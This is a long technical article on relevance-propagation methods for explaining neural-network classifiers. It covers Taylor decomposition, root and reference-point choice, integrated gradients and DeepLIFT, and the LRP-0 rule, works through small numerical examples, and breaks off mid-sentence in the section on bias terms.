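# Relevance propagation for explaining classifiers: Taylor decomposition, layer-wise relevance propagation and deep Taylor decomposition

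## What a relevance heatmap is meant to show

Relevance propagation is a family of methods for explaining single decisions of a classifier, most often a neural network that sorts images into classes. These methods take the score that the network gave an image and pass it backwards through the network, dividing it among the pixels. Each pixel's share is its relevance, and a heatmap displays the relevances of all pixels as an image. The best-known method is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). Montavon, Bach and colleagues derived some of LRP's rules from calculus in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015).

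The practical purpose of a relevance heatmap is to check what a network bases its classifications on. A network can label photographs correctly because it has learned what the object looks like or what tends to appear in the background, and its accuracy alone does not show which.

### The classifier, its score and its gradient

An image enters the network as a list of numbers. The network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, examined takes 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 numbers in all, and chooses among 1,000 classes. In between lie layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the layer below by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the result. If $a_j$ are the outputs of the layer below, $w_{jk}$ the weights leading to neuron $k$ and $b_k$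 its bias, the neuron's output (its activation) is

$$a_k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big).$$

The function max(0, z), called the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without it, a stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed when a decision is explained. In a convolutional network, the lower layers apply the same small set of weights at every position of the image. Pooling steps between these layers summarise each small neighbourhood, for example by keeping only its largest value.

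The last layer has one neuron for each class and no ReLU, and its outputs are called logits. The softmax then converts them into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. The probability of one class can go up merely because the scores of the others go down, so heatmaps usually explain the logit instead. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives this reason for maximising the logit when generating an image to represent a class. From here on, $f(x)$ stands for the score being explained and $x$ for the image.

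The partial derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ is the rate at which the score changes when pixel $i$ changes by a tiny amount and every other pixel stays fixed. The gradient, $\nabla f(x)$, is the list of these rates for all pixels. Computing it takes only one backward pass through the network, using the same algorithm as in training.

### Sensitivity and contribution

"Which pixels matter?" can mean two things. One is which changes to the pixels would raise or lower the score, which sensitivity analysis answers. The other is how much each pixel contributed to the score the image received, which requires decomposing the score. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a car detector. Sensitivity analysis shows what would make the image more or less of a car, while decomposition shows what makes it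 a car.

Sensitivity analysis scores a pixel by the size of its partial derivative, either as the absolute value or as the square. The squared version has a tidy sum:

$$\sum_i \Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2 = \|\nabla f(x)\|^2.$$

These scores therefore divide up the steepness of the function at $x$ rather than its value. Bach and colleagues object that a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its derivative there. For example, adding 100 to the bias of the output neuron raises the function's value by 100 but leaves every partial derivative unchanged.

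Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a photograph that a network correctly labels "rooster", in which yellow flowers cover part of the bird. They argue that a sensitivity map would highlight the flowers, because repainting those pixels as rooster would probably raise the score, even though yellow flowers are not evidence of a rooster. The LRP heatmap of the same photograph highlights the red comb and the wattle. The example illustrates the distinction well but is somewhat loose about gradients. The gradient at the original image describes the effect of tiny changes, and it may not predict the effect of replacing flowers with feathers, which is a large change to many pixels at once.

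Maps computed from real networks show a similar contrast. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) found large sensitivities on the empty street in an image of a scooter, whereas the LRP heatmap highlighted only scooter-like structures. Both comparisons come from the group that developed LRP, and a map that looks sensible to a person may still poorly reflect what the network computed. However, they show that the two kinds of map can differ greatly on the same image.

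Relevance can also be positive or negative, which separates evidence for a class from evidence against it. A sensitivity map made of squares or absolute values cannot make this distinction because its values are never negative. Samek and colleagues applied LRP to a document that a text classifier had assigned to a medical newsgroup. They found that words such as "sickness" and "discomfort" had positive relevance, while "astronaut" and "Shuttle", which were evidence for a newsgroup about space, had negative relevance.

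### The linear case

For a linear classifier without a bias, the score is already a sum with one term for each pixel:

$$f(x) = w \cdot x = \sum_i w_i x_i.$$

The obvious decomposition gives pixel $i$ the relevance $R_i = w_i x_i$. Sensitivity analysis gives it $w_i^2$ or $|w_i|$, which ignores the pixel's value. Suppose an image has three pixels with values 2, 0 and 1, and the classifier's weights are 3, 5 and −1. The score is 6 + 0 − 1 = 5. The contributions are 6, 0 and −1, and the squared sensitivities are 9, 25 and 1. Pixel 2 has the highest sensitivity because brightening it would raise the score faster than changing either of the others, but it contributed nothing because its value is zero. Samek and colleagues find it intuitive that a feature should count as relevant only if it is present and the classifier responds to it. The product $w_i x_i$ accounts for both conditions, but it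 assumes that a value of zero means absence, which depends on the image encoding.

Even here, a bias complicates the decomposition. With $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the products add up to $f(x) - b$, and $b$ belongs to no particular pixel. Bach and colleagues divide it equally among the $V$ inputs, so that $R_i = b/V + w_i x_i$. The relevances then add up to $f(x)$, but the equal split is only a convention. With a bias of 3 in the example above, pixel 2 would receive a relevance of 1 even though its value is zero.

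Dividing a nonlinear function's output among its inputs takes more than a convention about the bias. A neuron that computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and setting either input to zero reduces the output to 0. If an input's contribution is the amount by which the output drops when that input is set to zero, each input contributes 1, and the contributions add up to 2 rather than 1. The function can't be written as a sum of one term per input, so any method that produces such terms has to add a principle for choosing them.

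### Conservation and positivity

One way to look for that principle is to write down what a good heatmap must satisfy. Montavon and colleagues do this for a function $f$ that is never negative, where $f(x) = 0$ means that the object is absent and a larger value means that more of it is there, or that it is more probably there. They write $R_p(x)$ for the relevance of pixel $p$ in image $x$. A heatmapping, by which they mean the whole procedure that turns images into heatmaps, is *conservative* if the relevances always add up to the score:

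$$\forall x:\quad f(x) = \sum_p R_p(x).$$

It is *positive* if no relevance is ever below zero:

$$\forall x, p:\quad R_p(x) \ge 0.$$

A heatmapping with both properties is *consistent*. When the score is zero, the two conditions together require every relevance to be zero, so the map cannot contain positive and negative values that cancel out.

Conservation is also useful in practice because relevances are shares of a total and can be added. Summing the relevances of a pixel's three colour values gives the relevance of the pixel, and summing over the pixels in a region gives the relevance of the region. Samek and colleagues compared the relevance outside and inside the box around the object for the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard image collection. Most of the relevance lay inside the box for aeroplanes and sheep, but the surroundings received a much larger share for chairs and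 sofas, which suggests that the network recognised such furniture partly by the room.

Positivity is more contentious because it assumes, as Montavon and colleagues acknowledge, that the model contains no contradictory evidence, so no pixel can count against the object. The plain linear decomposition breaks this condition, since pixel 3 in the example contributes −1. The heatmap of the medical document that mentions astronauts also breaks it.

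The larger difficulty is that the two conditions together still permit almost any heatmap. Montavon and colleagues give two examples. The first spreads the score evenly, so that each of the $d$ pixels receives $f(x)/d$ whatever the image shows. The second assigns the entire score to the first pixel. Both are conservative and positive, and therefore consistent, but they are useless as explanations because they use no information about the network except its final score.

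Bach and colleagues had already constructed a subtler case, which does look inside the classifier. They take a function of the form $f(x) = b + \sum_d \alpha_d \phi_d(x_d)$, a linear classifier that first transforms each input $x_d$ by some function $\phi_d$, and divide the score in proportion to the absolute size of the terms:

$$R_d = f(x)\,\frac{|\alpha_d \phi_d(x_d)|}{\sum_{d'} |\alpha_{d'} \phi_{d'}(x_{d'})|}.$$

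The relevances add up to the score, and inputs with large terms get large shares. If all the terms are zero, each input gets an equal part of the bias. But every nonzero relevance has the same sign as the prediction. If the classifier finds a cat, even the pixels that lowered the score count as evidence for the cat. Bach and colleagues call this unrealistic for many classification problems.

For the three-pixel classifier with its score of 5, the candidates compare as follows.

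| Way of scoring the pixels | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Conservative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, w_i x_i | 6 | 0 | −1 | yes | no |
| Squared sensitivity, w_i² | 9 | 25 | 1 | no | yes |
| Score spread evenly | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | yes | yes |
| Whole score to the first pixel | 5 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| Shares by absolute size | 4.29 | 0 | 0.71 | yes | yes |

The last row shows that, whenever the score is positive, the division Bach and colleagues gave as a bad example meets the definition of consistency that Montavon and colleagues published later the same year, while the division most people would accept for a linear classifier fails it. Researchers therefore disagree about whether negative relevance is a defect or information, and different propagation rules reflect different answers.

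Measurements that rely on conservation have the same problem. If a method spread the score evenly over the image, the relevance inside a box would equal the box's share of the image area, and comparing sheep with sofas would only compare how large they appear in photographs. The value of the comparison therefore depends on how the method assigns the shares, which conservation does not determine. Montavon and colleagues accept this. They do not think it possible to list every property that a meaningful heatmap should have, and they let the choice of algorithm, for instance one derived from a mathematical model, supply the missing requirements implicitly.

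### Where the idea came from

Relevance heatmaps built on several lines of work from before 2015. Gradient explanations are among the older ones. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) defined the explanation of a single prediction as the gradient of the class probability. Simonyan and colleagues applied gradients to large image networks. Their saliency map gives each pixel the absolute value of the derivative of the class score, taking the largest of the three colour channels. They interpreted the map as showing which pixels need to change least to affect the score most. This is a form of sensitivity analysis. The published formula does not multiply the gradient by the image, although Montavon and colleagues describe the method that way. The maps could still be used to locate objects. In the localisation task of a 2013 competition, the method had an error of 46.4 percent,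 against 29.9 percent for the winner, with a network trained using only image labels.

Zeiler and Fergus picked one activation, set all others in its layer to zero, and ran the signal back to the pixels, undoing each step in turn. They put pooled values back where the maxima had been, applied a ReLU, and filtered with the flipped weights. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this matches computing a gradient except at the ReLUs. A gradient passes through a ReLU where the neuron's input was positive in the forward pass, whereas Zeiler and Fergus's signal passes where it is itself positive. The resulting images show what kind of pattern excites a neuron, but their pixel values are not shares of the neuron's activation. Landecker, Thomure and colleagues (2013), in *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*, came closer to LRP with a method they named contribution propagation.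 Montavon and colleagues, in their 2017 tutorial, credit them with proposing the propagation approach.

The idea of decomposing a prediction has an older source in labour economics. In 1973 Ronald Oaxaca wanted to know how much of an earnings gap between two groups reflects differences in their characteristics, such as schooling, and how much remains unexplained and may point to discrimination. As Bazen, Joutard and Magdalou (2016), in *An Oaxaca Decomposition for Nonlinear Models*, set it out, one fits a linear regression to each group, and the explained part of the gap is then

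$$\sum_j \hat\beta_j\,(\bar x_{M,j} - \bar x_{F,j}),$$

where $\bar x_{M,j}$ and $\bar x_{F,j}$ are the average values of characteristic $j$ in groups $M$ and $F$, and $\hat\beta_j$ is the coefficient estimated for group $M$. Each characteristic receives a weight times a difference, as a pixel does in the linear classifier, except that the comparison is with another group instead of with zero. The method has a known weakness, in that the size of the components depends on which group serves as the reference.

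Bazen and Joutard (2013), in *The Taylor Decomposition*, showed that Oaxaca's formula is a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by its value and slope at one point. This let them extend the formula to nonlinear models by replacing the regression coefficients with derivatives. They point out that nonlinear models always leave a remainder that belongs to no single variable, unless one chooses an ad hoc or tautological basis for the decomposition. Montavon and colleagues used this expansion as the theoretical foundation for assigning relevance to pixels. The image replaces one of Oaxaca's two groups, and a root point, an input for which the score is zero, replaces the other.

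## Taylor decomposition and the choice of reference point

Taylor decomposition explains a score by comparing the image with a root point, an image whose score is zero. It treats the whole network as one function from pixels to score, without using the layers in between. Most of the method's difficulties come from choosing the root point.

### Expanding the score around a root

Write $\tilde x$ for the root. The first-order Taylor expansion of the score around it is

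$$f(x) = f(\tilde x) + \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big|_{\tilde x}(x_p - \tilde x_p) + \varepsilon.$$

The term $f(\tilde x)$ is zero because $\tilde x$ is a root, and $\varepsilon$ is the error, which collects everything that the slopes at $\tilde x$ miss. That leaves a sum with one term per pixel, and these terms are the relevances:

$$R_p(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big|_{\tilde x}(x_p - \tilde x_p).$$

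A pixel therefore receives relevance if its value in the image differs from its value at the root and the classifier's output is sensitive to that pixel at the root. For a linear classifier without a bias, the all-zero image is a root, and the formula gives the contributions $w_i x_i$.

Montavon and colleagues illustrate the idea with an imagined building detector. For a photograph of a building, the root is the same photograph with the building blurred away. The trees and the sky are identical in the two pictures, so they receive no relevance, and the heatmap shows only the building.

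The relevances add up to $f(x) - \varepsilon$, so the heatmap is conservative only when the error $\varepsilon$ is zero. Montavon and colleagues leave the error undistributed because most of its terms involve several pixels, and it is unclear how to divide such terms among them.

### Finding a root

Bach and colleagues consider classifiers for which a positive score means that the object is present and a negative score that it is absent. A score of zero then means maximal uncertainty, and the relevances explain what moved the classifier away from it. They ask for a root close to the image in Euclidean distance to keep the approximation error small. Montavon and colleagues give a more intuitive reason for closeness, which is that a good root is an image with the object removed and as little else changed as possible.

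One of the two search procedures that Bach and colleagues propose needs only other, unlabeled images. It picks an image whose score has the opposite sign to that of $x$ and draws a straight line from it to $x$. If the score is continuous, it must cross zero somewhere on that line, and repeatedly narrowing the interval locates the crossing. Each candidate image yields one root. The user can keep the root with the smallest error or average the heatmaps from several good ones. The procedure is simple, but a point between a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a street superimposes the two. It differs from the cat photograph almost everywhere, including the background, unlike the example of the blurred building.

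The alternative is to look for the nearest root directly:

$$\min_{\xi}\ \|\xi - x\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\xi) = 0,\ \ \xi \in \mathcal X,$$

where $\mathcal X$ is the set of permissible inputs. Montavon and colleagues point out a convenient property of the solution. For a smooth function, the gradient at the nearest root points in the same direction as $x - \tilde x$, so that $x - \tilde x = c\,\nabla f(\tilde x)$ for some positive number $c$. Each relevance is then $c$ times a squared derivative and cannot be negative.

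This guarantee of positivity has a drawback, which the three-pixel classifier from the previous section illustrates. Its weights are 3, 5 and −1, the image is (2, 0, 1) and the score is 5. If pixel values can be any real number, the nearest root is about (1.57, −0.71, 1.14), and the relevances are 1.29, 3.57 and 0.14, which add up to exactly 5. But most of the score goes to pixel 2, whose value is zero, and pixel 3, which counted against the class, now counts slightly in favour. The root also contains a negative pixel value, which many image encodings do not allow, so the restriction to $\mathcal X$ matters.

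Another problem arises when the score can never be negative, as Montavon and colleagues assume elsewhere in the same work. A smooth nonnegative function has its minimum at every root, so its gradient there is zero and the heatmap is empty. In their test on handwritten digits, they instead of a root used the nearest point where the score had fallen below a tenth of its original value, but the heatmaps still lost a large fraction of the relevance.

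### Sensitivity analysis as an expansion at a tiny distance

The same formula also covers sensitivity analysis. Montavon and colleagues take a tiny step from the image in the direction in which the score falls fastest, to $\xi = x - \delta\,\nabla f(x)$ with $\delta$ small, and expand the score there. Over such a short distance the function is practically linear, so the error vanishes:

$$f(x) = f(\xi) + \sum_p \delta\Big(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big)^2.$$

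The terms in the sum are the squared sensitivities, scaled by $\delta$. Because $\xi$ is not a root, they do not add up to the full score. In the three-pixel example with $\delta = 0.001$, the pixels receive 0.009, 0.025 and 0.001, a total of 0.035 out of a score of 5. The other 4.965 remains in $f(\xi)$ and is not assigned to any pixel, so only the relative sizes of the pixel values are meaningful.

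A step of $\delta = 1/7$ reaches the nearest root of this classifier, and the relevances are then proportional to the squared sensitivities. For a nonlinear classifier the two maps usually differ, because the gradient changes along the path to the root. Bach and colleagues warn that following the gradient from the image may lead to a local optimum where the score still has the same sign, without ever reaching a root.

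### Two valid roots, two explanations

The choice of root determines the relevance scores even when the expansion is exact. For example, consider the score $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 - 1$ for two pixels with values between 0 and 1, which is the neuron from the previous section without its ReLU. The image (1, 1) has a score of 1. Every point where the two values add up to 1 is a root, and because the function is linear, the expansion around any of these roots has zero error.

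| Root | Distance from (1, 1) | Relevance of pixel 1 | Relevance of pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.82 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

All four explanations are conservative and positive. Any division of the score into two non-negative shares corresponds to some root between (0, 1) and (1, 0). Taylor's theorem justifies each as an answer to a different question, such as "why is the score higher than it would be with pixel 1 dark?"

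Choosing the nearest root gives the equal split here, which looks reasonable, but distance depends on the units of the inputs. If someone records pixel 1 on a scale from 0 to 10 and reduces its weight to 0.1 to compensate, the classifier's decisions stay the same, but the nearest root now gives pixel 1 a relevance of about 0.01 and pixel 2 about 0.99. This matters less for photographs, whose pixels normally share one scale, than for data such as medical records that mix ages with blood pressures.

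### What goes wrong in deep networks

A deep ReLU network is piecewise linear. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) defines the linear region of an input as the set of points that have the same gradient as the input and can be reached from it without passing through a point with a different gradient. The first-order expansion is exact inside this region, but according to the paper its error has no bound outside, where the gradient may differ substantially. The paper also proves that an admissible root must lie in the input's linear region.

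Even in a one-pixel network, Taylor decomposition can assign the pixel far more relevance than the score it is meant to explain. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\ 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the score is 1. The only root is $x = 0$, which lies outside the flat region containing the input. The slope at the root is 1, so Taylor decomposition assigns the pixel a relevance of 1 × 2 = 2, twice the score. At $x = 100$ the relevance would be 100, although the score would still be 1.

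Valid roots are even harder to find in large networks because, as Sixt and Landgraf note, the linear regions of these networks are tiny, and in the worst case the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. A valid root would have to lie in a very small neighbourhood of the image, and that neighbourhood may not contain one.

The nearest root is often close to the image, but this creates another problem. Small, carefully chosen changes to an image, known as adversarial perturbations, can alter a network's output drastically while a person sees no difference. The nearest root can differ from the image by such a change. This can happen even with a linear model. Suppose the score depends on 150,000 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and the score equals 10. The nearest root (ignoring the limits of the scale) then changes each input by about 0.0007. Minimising distance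 was supposed to remove the building and leave its surroundings alone, but the building is still there, and the heatmap gives every input the same relevance.

The search for the nearest root can also fail. The set of points where a deep network's score is zero has a complicated shape, so the minimisation problem may be non-convex, and an algorithm can settle on a root that is nearest only among its neighbours. The search also takes many evaluations of the network for each image. The remaining difficulty that Sixt and Landgraf list is that a deep network's gradient may be noisy even when its score is accurate, so two almost identical roots can produce quite different heatmaps.

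One type of network escapes most of this. If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying the image by a positive number $t$ multiplies the score by $t$. Montavon and colleagues, in their 2017 tutorial, use this property to shrink the image towards zero. The shrunken image stays in the same linear region, its score approaches zero, and in the limit the relevances are

$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,x_i.$$

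This is gradient × input, and in this special case it accounts for the whole score without any search. People also apply the formula to networks with biases, where it generally doesn't add up to the score. It can still be interpreted relative to a reference point of zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero.

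### Zero depends on the encoding

What an all-zero image looks like depends on the pixel encoding, so zero is not a neutral reference point. The image is black if black is stored as 0 and white as 1, but white if black is stored as −1 and white as 0. Many image pipelines first subtract the average colour, so a pixel with value zero has the average colour.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, turned this into a test. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They then built a second network for the same digits with pixel values between −1 and 0. It has the same weights, but they replaced each first-layer bias $b$ with $b - w^\top m$, where $m$ is the constant added to the inputs, to cancel the shift exactly. The two networks therefore have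 the same gradients and give the same output for every digit. Kindermans and colleagues argue that a reliable method should also give the same heatmap for both, a requirement they call input invariance.

The three-pixel classifier shows why some methods fail. Adding 1 to every pixel turns the image into (3, 1, 2), and a bias of −7 keeps the score at 5. The products of weight and pixel value change from 6, 0 and −1 to 9, 5 and −2. Pixel 2 goes from irrelevant to strongly relevant, although what the picture shows and the decision are unchanged.

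Kindermans and colleagues found that plain gradients passed the test, as expected, and that methods that use a reference point passed or failed depending on the point chosen. In a second version of the test, they added a checkered pattern to the inputs instead of a uniform shift.

| Method and reference | Same heatmap after a uniform shift | Same heatmap after a checkered shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | no | no |
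| Integrated gradients, all-zero reference | no | no |
| Integrated gradients, black reference | yes | no |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, zero root | no | no |
| Deep Taylor decomposition, root learned from data | yes | yes |

"Black" here means an image filled with the smallest pixel value in the dataset. This image shifts equally when the same constant is added to every pixel in the dataset, but it does not follow a shift that varies from pixel to pixel. The learned root comes from PatternAttribution, which uses the covariance between a neuron's inputs and its output. Adding a constant to the inputs does not change this covariance.

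Finally, they drew a cat and calculated the shift that would make gradient × input show the cat as the explanation for a digit. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The cat appeared in the heatmaps of every method in the table except the one with the learned root.

The failure follows from algebra, so it does not depend on the network being small, but it is less general than the cat example suggests. Integrated gradients depends on the difference between the image and the reference and on the gradients between them. If the user shifts the reference in the same way as the data, the difference and the gradients stay the same, and so does the heatmap. The black reference failed on the checkered shift because its definition did not shift it by the same pattern. Kindermans and colleagues say that normalising the data to undo the shift would fix many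 of the methods, though they do not consider this a systematic solution. Gradient × input is harder to correct than integrated gradients because its formula contains no reference to adjust.

### DeepLIFT and integrated gradients

Two methods from 2017 take the reference $x'$ as an explicit input and divide the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ among the pixels. The user can choose any reference, so it need not be a root of $f$.

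Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, introduced DeepLIFT, which runs both the image and the reference through the network and records the difference in each neuron's activation. For a ReLU, it replaces the slope with the ratio of the change in output to the change in input. These ratios, called multipliers, combine from layer to layer much as derivatives do, so one backward pass gives the contribution of every pixel.

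In the one-pixel network above, with the reference at 0 and the image at 2, the input of the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio of the output change to the input change is one half. The pixel changed by 2, so its contribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the score. Gradient × input assigns it 0 because the function is flat at the image.

DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in attribution. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single ReLU with a bias of −10. When its input rises just above 10, gradient × input abruptly assigns slightly more than 10 to the input and −10 to the bias, although the output is only slightly above zero. DeepLIFT, with a reference of zero, assigns this small output to the input and nothing to the bias.

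Sundararajan and colleagues object that the ratios do not obey the chain rule exactly, so DeepLIFT can give different results for two networks that compute the same function. They make the same objection to LRP. Their own method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the reference to the image and averages the gradient along the way:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

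In the one-pixel network, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is one half and the relevance is again 1. The sum of all relevances equals $f(x) - f(x')$, with no error term, because the method averages the gradient over the whole line rather than extrapolating from one linear region. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the correct value.

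Two methods can give different attributions even when they use the same reference point. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with the reference (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole score of 1 to $x_1$. Changing the inputs from 0 to their actual values one at a time and averaging over both orders assigns one half to each. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

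### Choosing a reference

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference whose score is near zero, so that the relevances roughly add up to the input's score. They say the reference should also contain no signal, and they suggest a black image for object recognition. A photograph of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change could also score zero for "elephant", but comparing the input with it would bring features of that photograph into the heatmap. Shrikumar and colleagues let the choice depend more on the application. They use an all-zero image for handwritten digits, whose background is black. For DNA sequences they use either the average frequencies of the four letters or many shuffled copies of the original sequence.

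A black reference image is a statistical outlier for most trained models, according to *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020), so the comparison starts from an implausible point. It also hides dark objects, because a black pixel does not differ from the reference and so receives zero relevance, however much the network relies on it. To avoid this, *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) proposes expected gradients, which draws references from the whole dataset so that no single pixel value is unimportant by definition.

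Recent measurements suggest that the choice of reference has large effects. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares three references on 500 ImageNet photographs using DiffID, a score that is higher when a heatmap ranks highly the pixels that most affect the output. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with an all-zero image, 0.272 with an average-coloured one and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. Guided integrated gradients, a variant that adapts its path to the model, did best with the average colour. The paper's own method, whose score changed least between references, did best with the all-zero image. The best reference can therefore differ between methods, even on the same network and images.

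Outside photography, the choice of reference point depends more on the subject. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) deals with microscope slides of tissue, which the classifier receives as lists of numerical features. An all-zero list may have an unintended meaning, and the dataset average is skewed towards the more common class. The paper instead compares slides that contain a tumour with patches from slides that do not, to find what distinguishes the two. Reference points are less obvious for weather and climate models. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) considers a seasonal average, a reference forecast or another run of the same forecast, depending on the aim of the explanation. It warns that an average state may never occur. Its experiment on the Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of chaotic motion, used the average state as the reference and found that all variables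 had little importance near the centre of the system's range.

Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, define the reference by the network's output instead of its input. Their reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability, which they treat as "no information". Starting from the image, their method changes the input step by step until the prediction approaches this state, and adds up the gradients along the path. This returns to the idea of Bach and colleagues that an explanation should start from maximal uncertainty, and extends it to many classes at once. The old risk remains that a network may become uncertain about an image that looks unchanged to a person. Martino and Tschiatschek limit the size of each step and penalise changes that vary sharply from pixel to pixel. Across six image networks, their method improved most clearly on one measure of heatmap quality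 and was only competitive on others, so the evidence for it is still modest.

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) ask researchers to state the reference point whenever they publish a heatmap. They hold that every method that divides a prediction among its inputs has one, whether or not it appears in the formula. Bach and colleagues, by contrast, present LRP as needing no point other than the image. Yet Kindermans and colleagues equate LRP with the zero-root version of deep Taylor decomposition that they tested, and its heatmaps changed when only the input encoding changed.

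## How layer-wise relevance propagation passes scores backwards

Unlike Taylor decomposition, LRP works through the network one layer at a time. It starts with the score at the output neuron and divides it among the neurons of the layer below. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and so on down to the pixels. Each division involves only one neuron and its inputs, so LRP can use a short formula and doesn't have to search for a root point.

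The following network is small enough to calculate by hand. Its inputs are $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, it has no biases, and two hidden ReLU neurons feed one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - 0.5x_2) = 1,\qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2) = 3,\qquad f = 4h_1 - h_2 = 1.$$

The second input lowers the class score. Setting it to zero would raise the score from 1 to 7, because $h_1$ would rise to 2 and $h_2$ would fall to 1. Setting the first input to zero would lower the score to −2.

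### Messages between neurons

Bach and colleagues describe the backward pass in terms of messages. The message $R_{j\leftarrow k}$ is the part of neuron $k$'s relevance that goes to neuron $j$ in the layer below. Two sums govern the messages:

$$R_j = \sum_k R_{j\leftarrow k} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_j R_{j\leftarrow k} = R_k.$$

The left-hand equation defines a neuron's relevance as the total of the messages that arrive from above. The right-hand equation requires each neuron to pass on exactly as much relevance as it has. Together they guarantee conservation, because one can add up the messages between two layers in either order:

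$$\sum_j R_j = \sum_j \sum_k R_{j\leftarrow k} = \sum_k \sum_j R_{j\leftarrow k} = \sum_k R_k.$$

The relevances in every layer therefore have the same total. The total at the top is $f(x)$, so the pixel relevances also add up to $f(x)$.

This is stricter than conservation alone, which would allow relevance to vanish at one neuron and reappear at another in the same layer. It still does not determine the size of the individual messages, so Bach and colleagues present LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms can meet. They also suggest an ordering requirement. If a neuron has positive relevance and a positive total input, the larger of two positive contributors should receive at least as large a message as the smaller. All the rules below respect this ordering when the activations are non-negative, but they differ greatly in how they treat negative contributions.

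### LRP-0, the proportional rule

The simplest rule divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input contributed to its activation. Write $z_{jk} = a_j w_{jk}$ for the contribution of neuron $j$ to neuron $k$, and $z_k = \sum_j z_{jk} + b_k$ for the total before the ReLU. The message is then

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk}}{z_k}\,R_k.$$

Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, an overview of the method, call this rule LRP-0.

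In the small network, the output neuron has a relevance of 1 and receives contributions of 4 and −3. The hidden neurons therefore get relevances of 4 and −3. The first hidden neuron received 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, which add up to 1, so it sends them 8 and −4. The second received 1 and 2, which add up to 3, so it divides its −3 into −1 and −2. The inputs end up with

$$R_1 = 8 - 1 = 7, \qquad R_2 = -4 - 2 = -6.$$

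The total is 1, as it should be. Both messages to $x_2$ are negative because it inhibited the first hidden neuron, which counts for the class, and excited the second, which counts against the class. Its relevance of −6 matches the effect of removing it, which would raise the score by 6. The relevance of $x_1$ is 7, but removing $x_1$ lowers the score by only 3, because the first hidden neuron's output reaches zero partway and cannot fall further.

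Bach and colleagues applied this rule to networks trained on handwritten digits, with three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons each. In images of a 4, the blank area between the two upper tips received strongly positive relevance for the class "4" and negative relevance for the class "9", because a 9 would have a stroke there to close the loop. A missing stroke can therefore be evidence. This result depends on the encoding, in which white was −1 and black was 1. With white at 0, the factor $a_j$ in every LRP-0 message would have made the relevance of the blank area zero.

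The example also shows a weakness of the rule, which is that it can produce large positive and negative relevances that mostly cancel. The total stays at 1 from layer to layer, but the absolute values add up to 1 at the output, 7 in the hidden layer and 13 at the inputs. A neuron with contributions of 10 and −9.9 would send out 100 times its relevance in one message and −99 times in the other. Bach and colleagues point out that the messages have no upper bound as $z_k$ approaches zero. The other rules limit them in different ways.

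### Relevance that goes to the bias

With a bias, LRP-0 no longer conserves relevance exactly. The bias is part of $z_k$, but it isn't a neuron in the layer below and cannot pass anything further down. Adding up the messages from neuron $k$ gives

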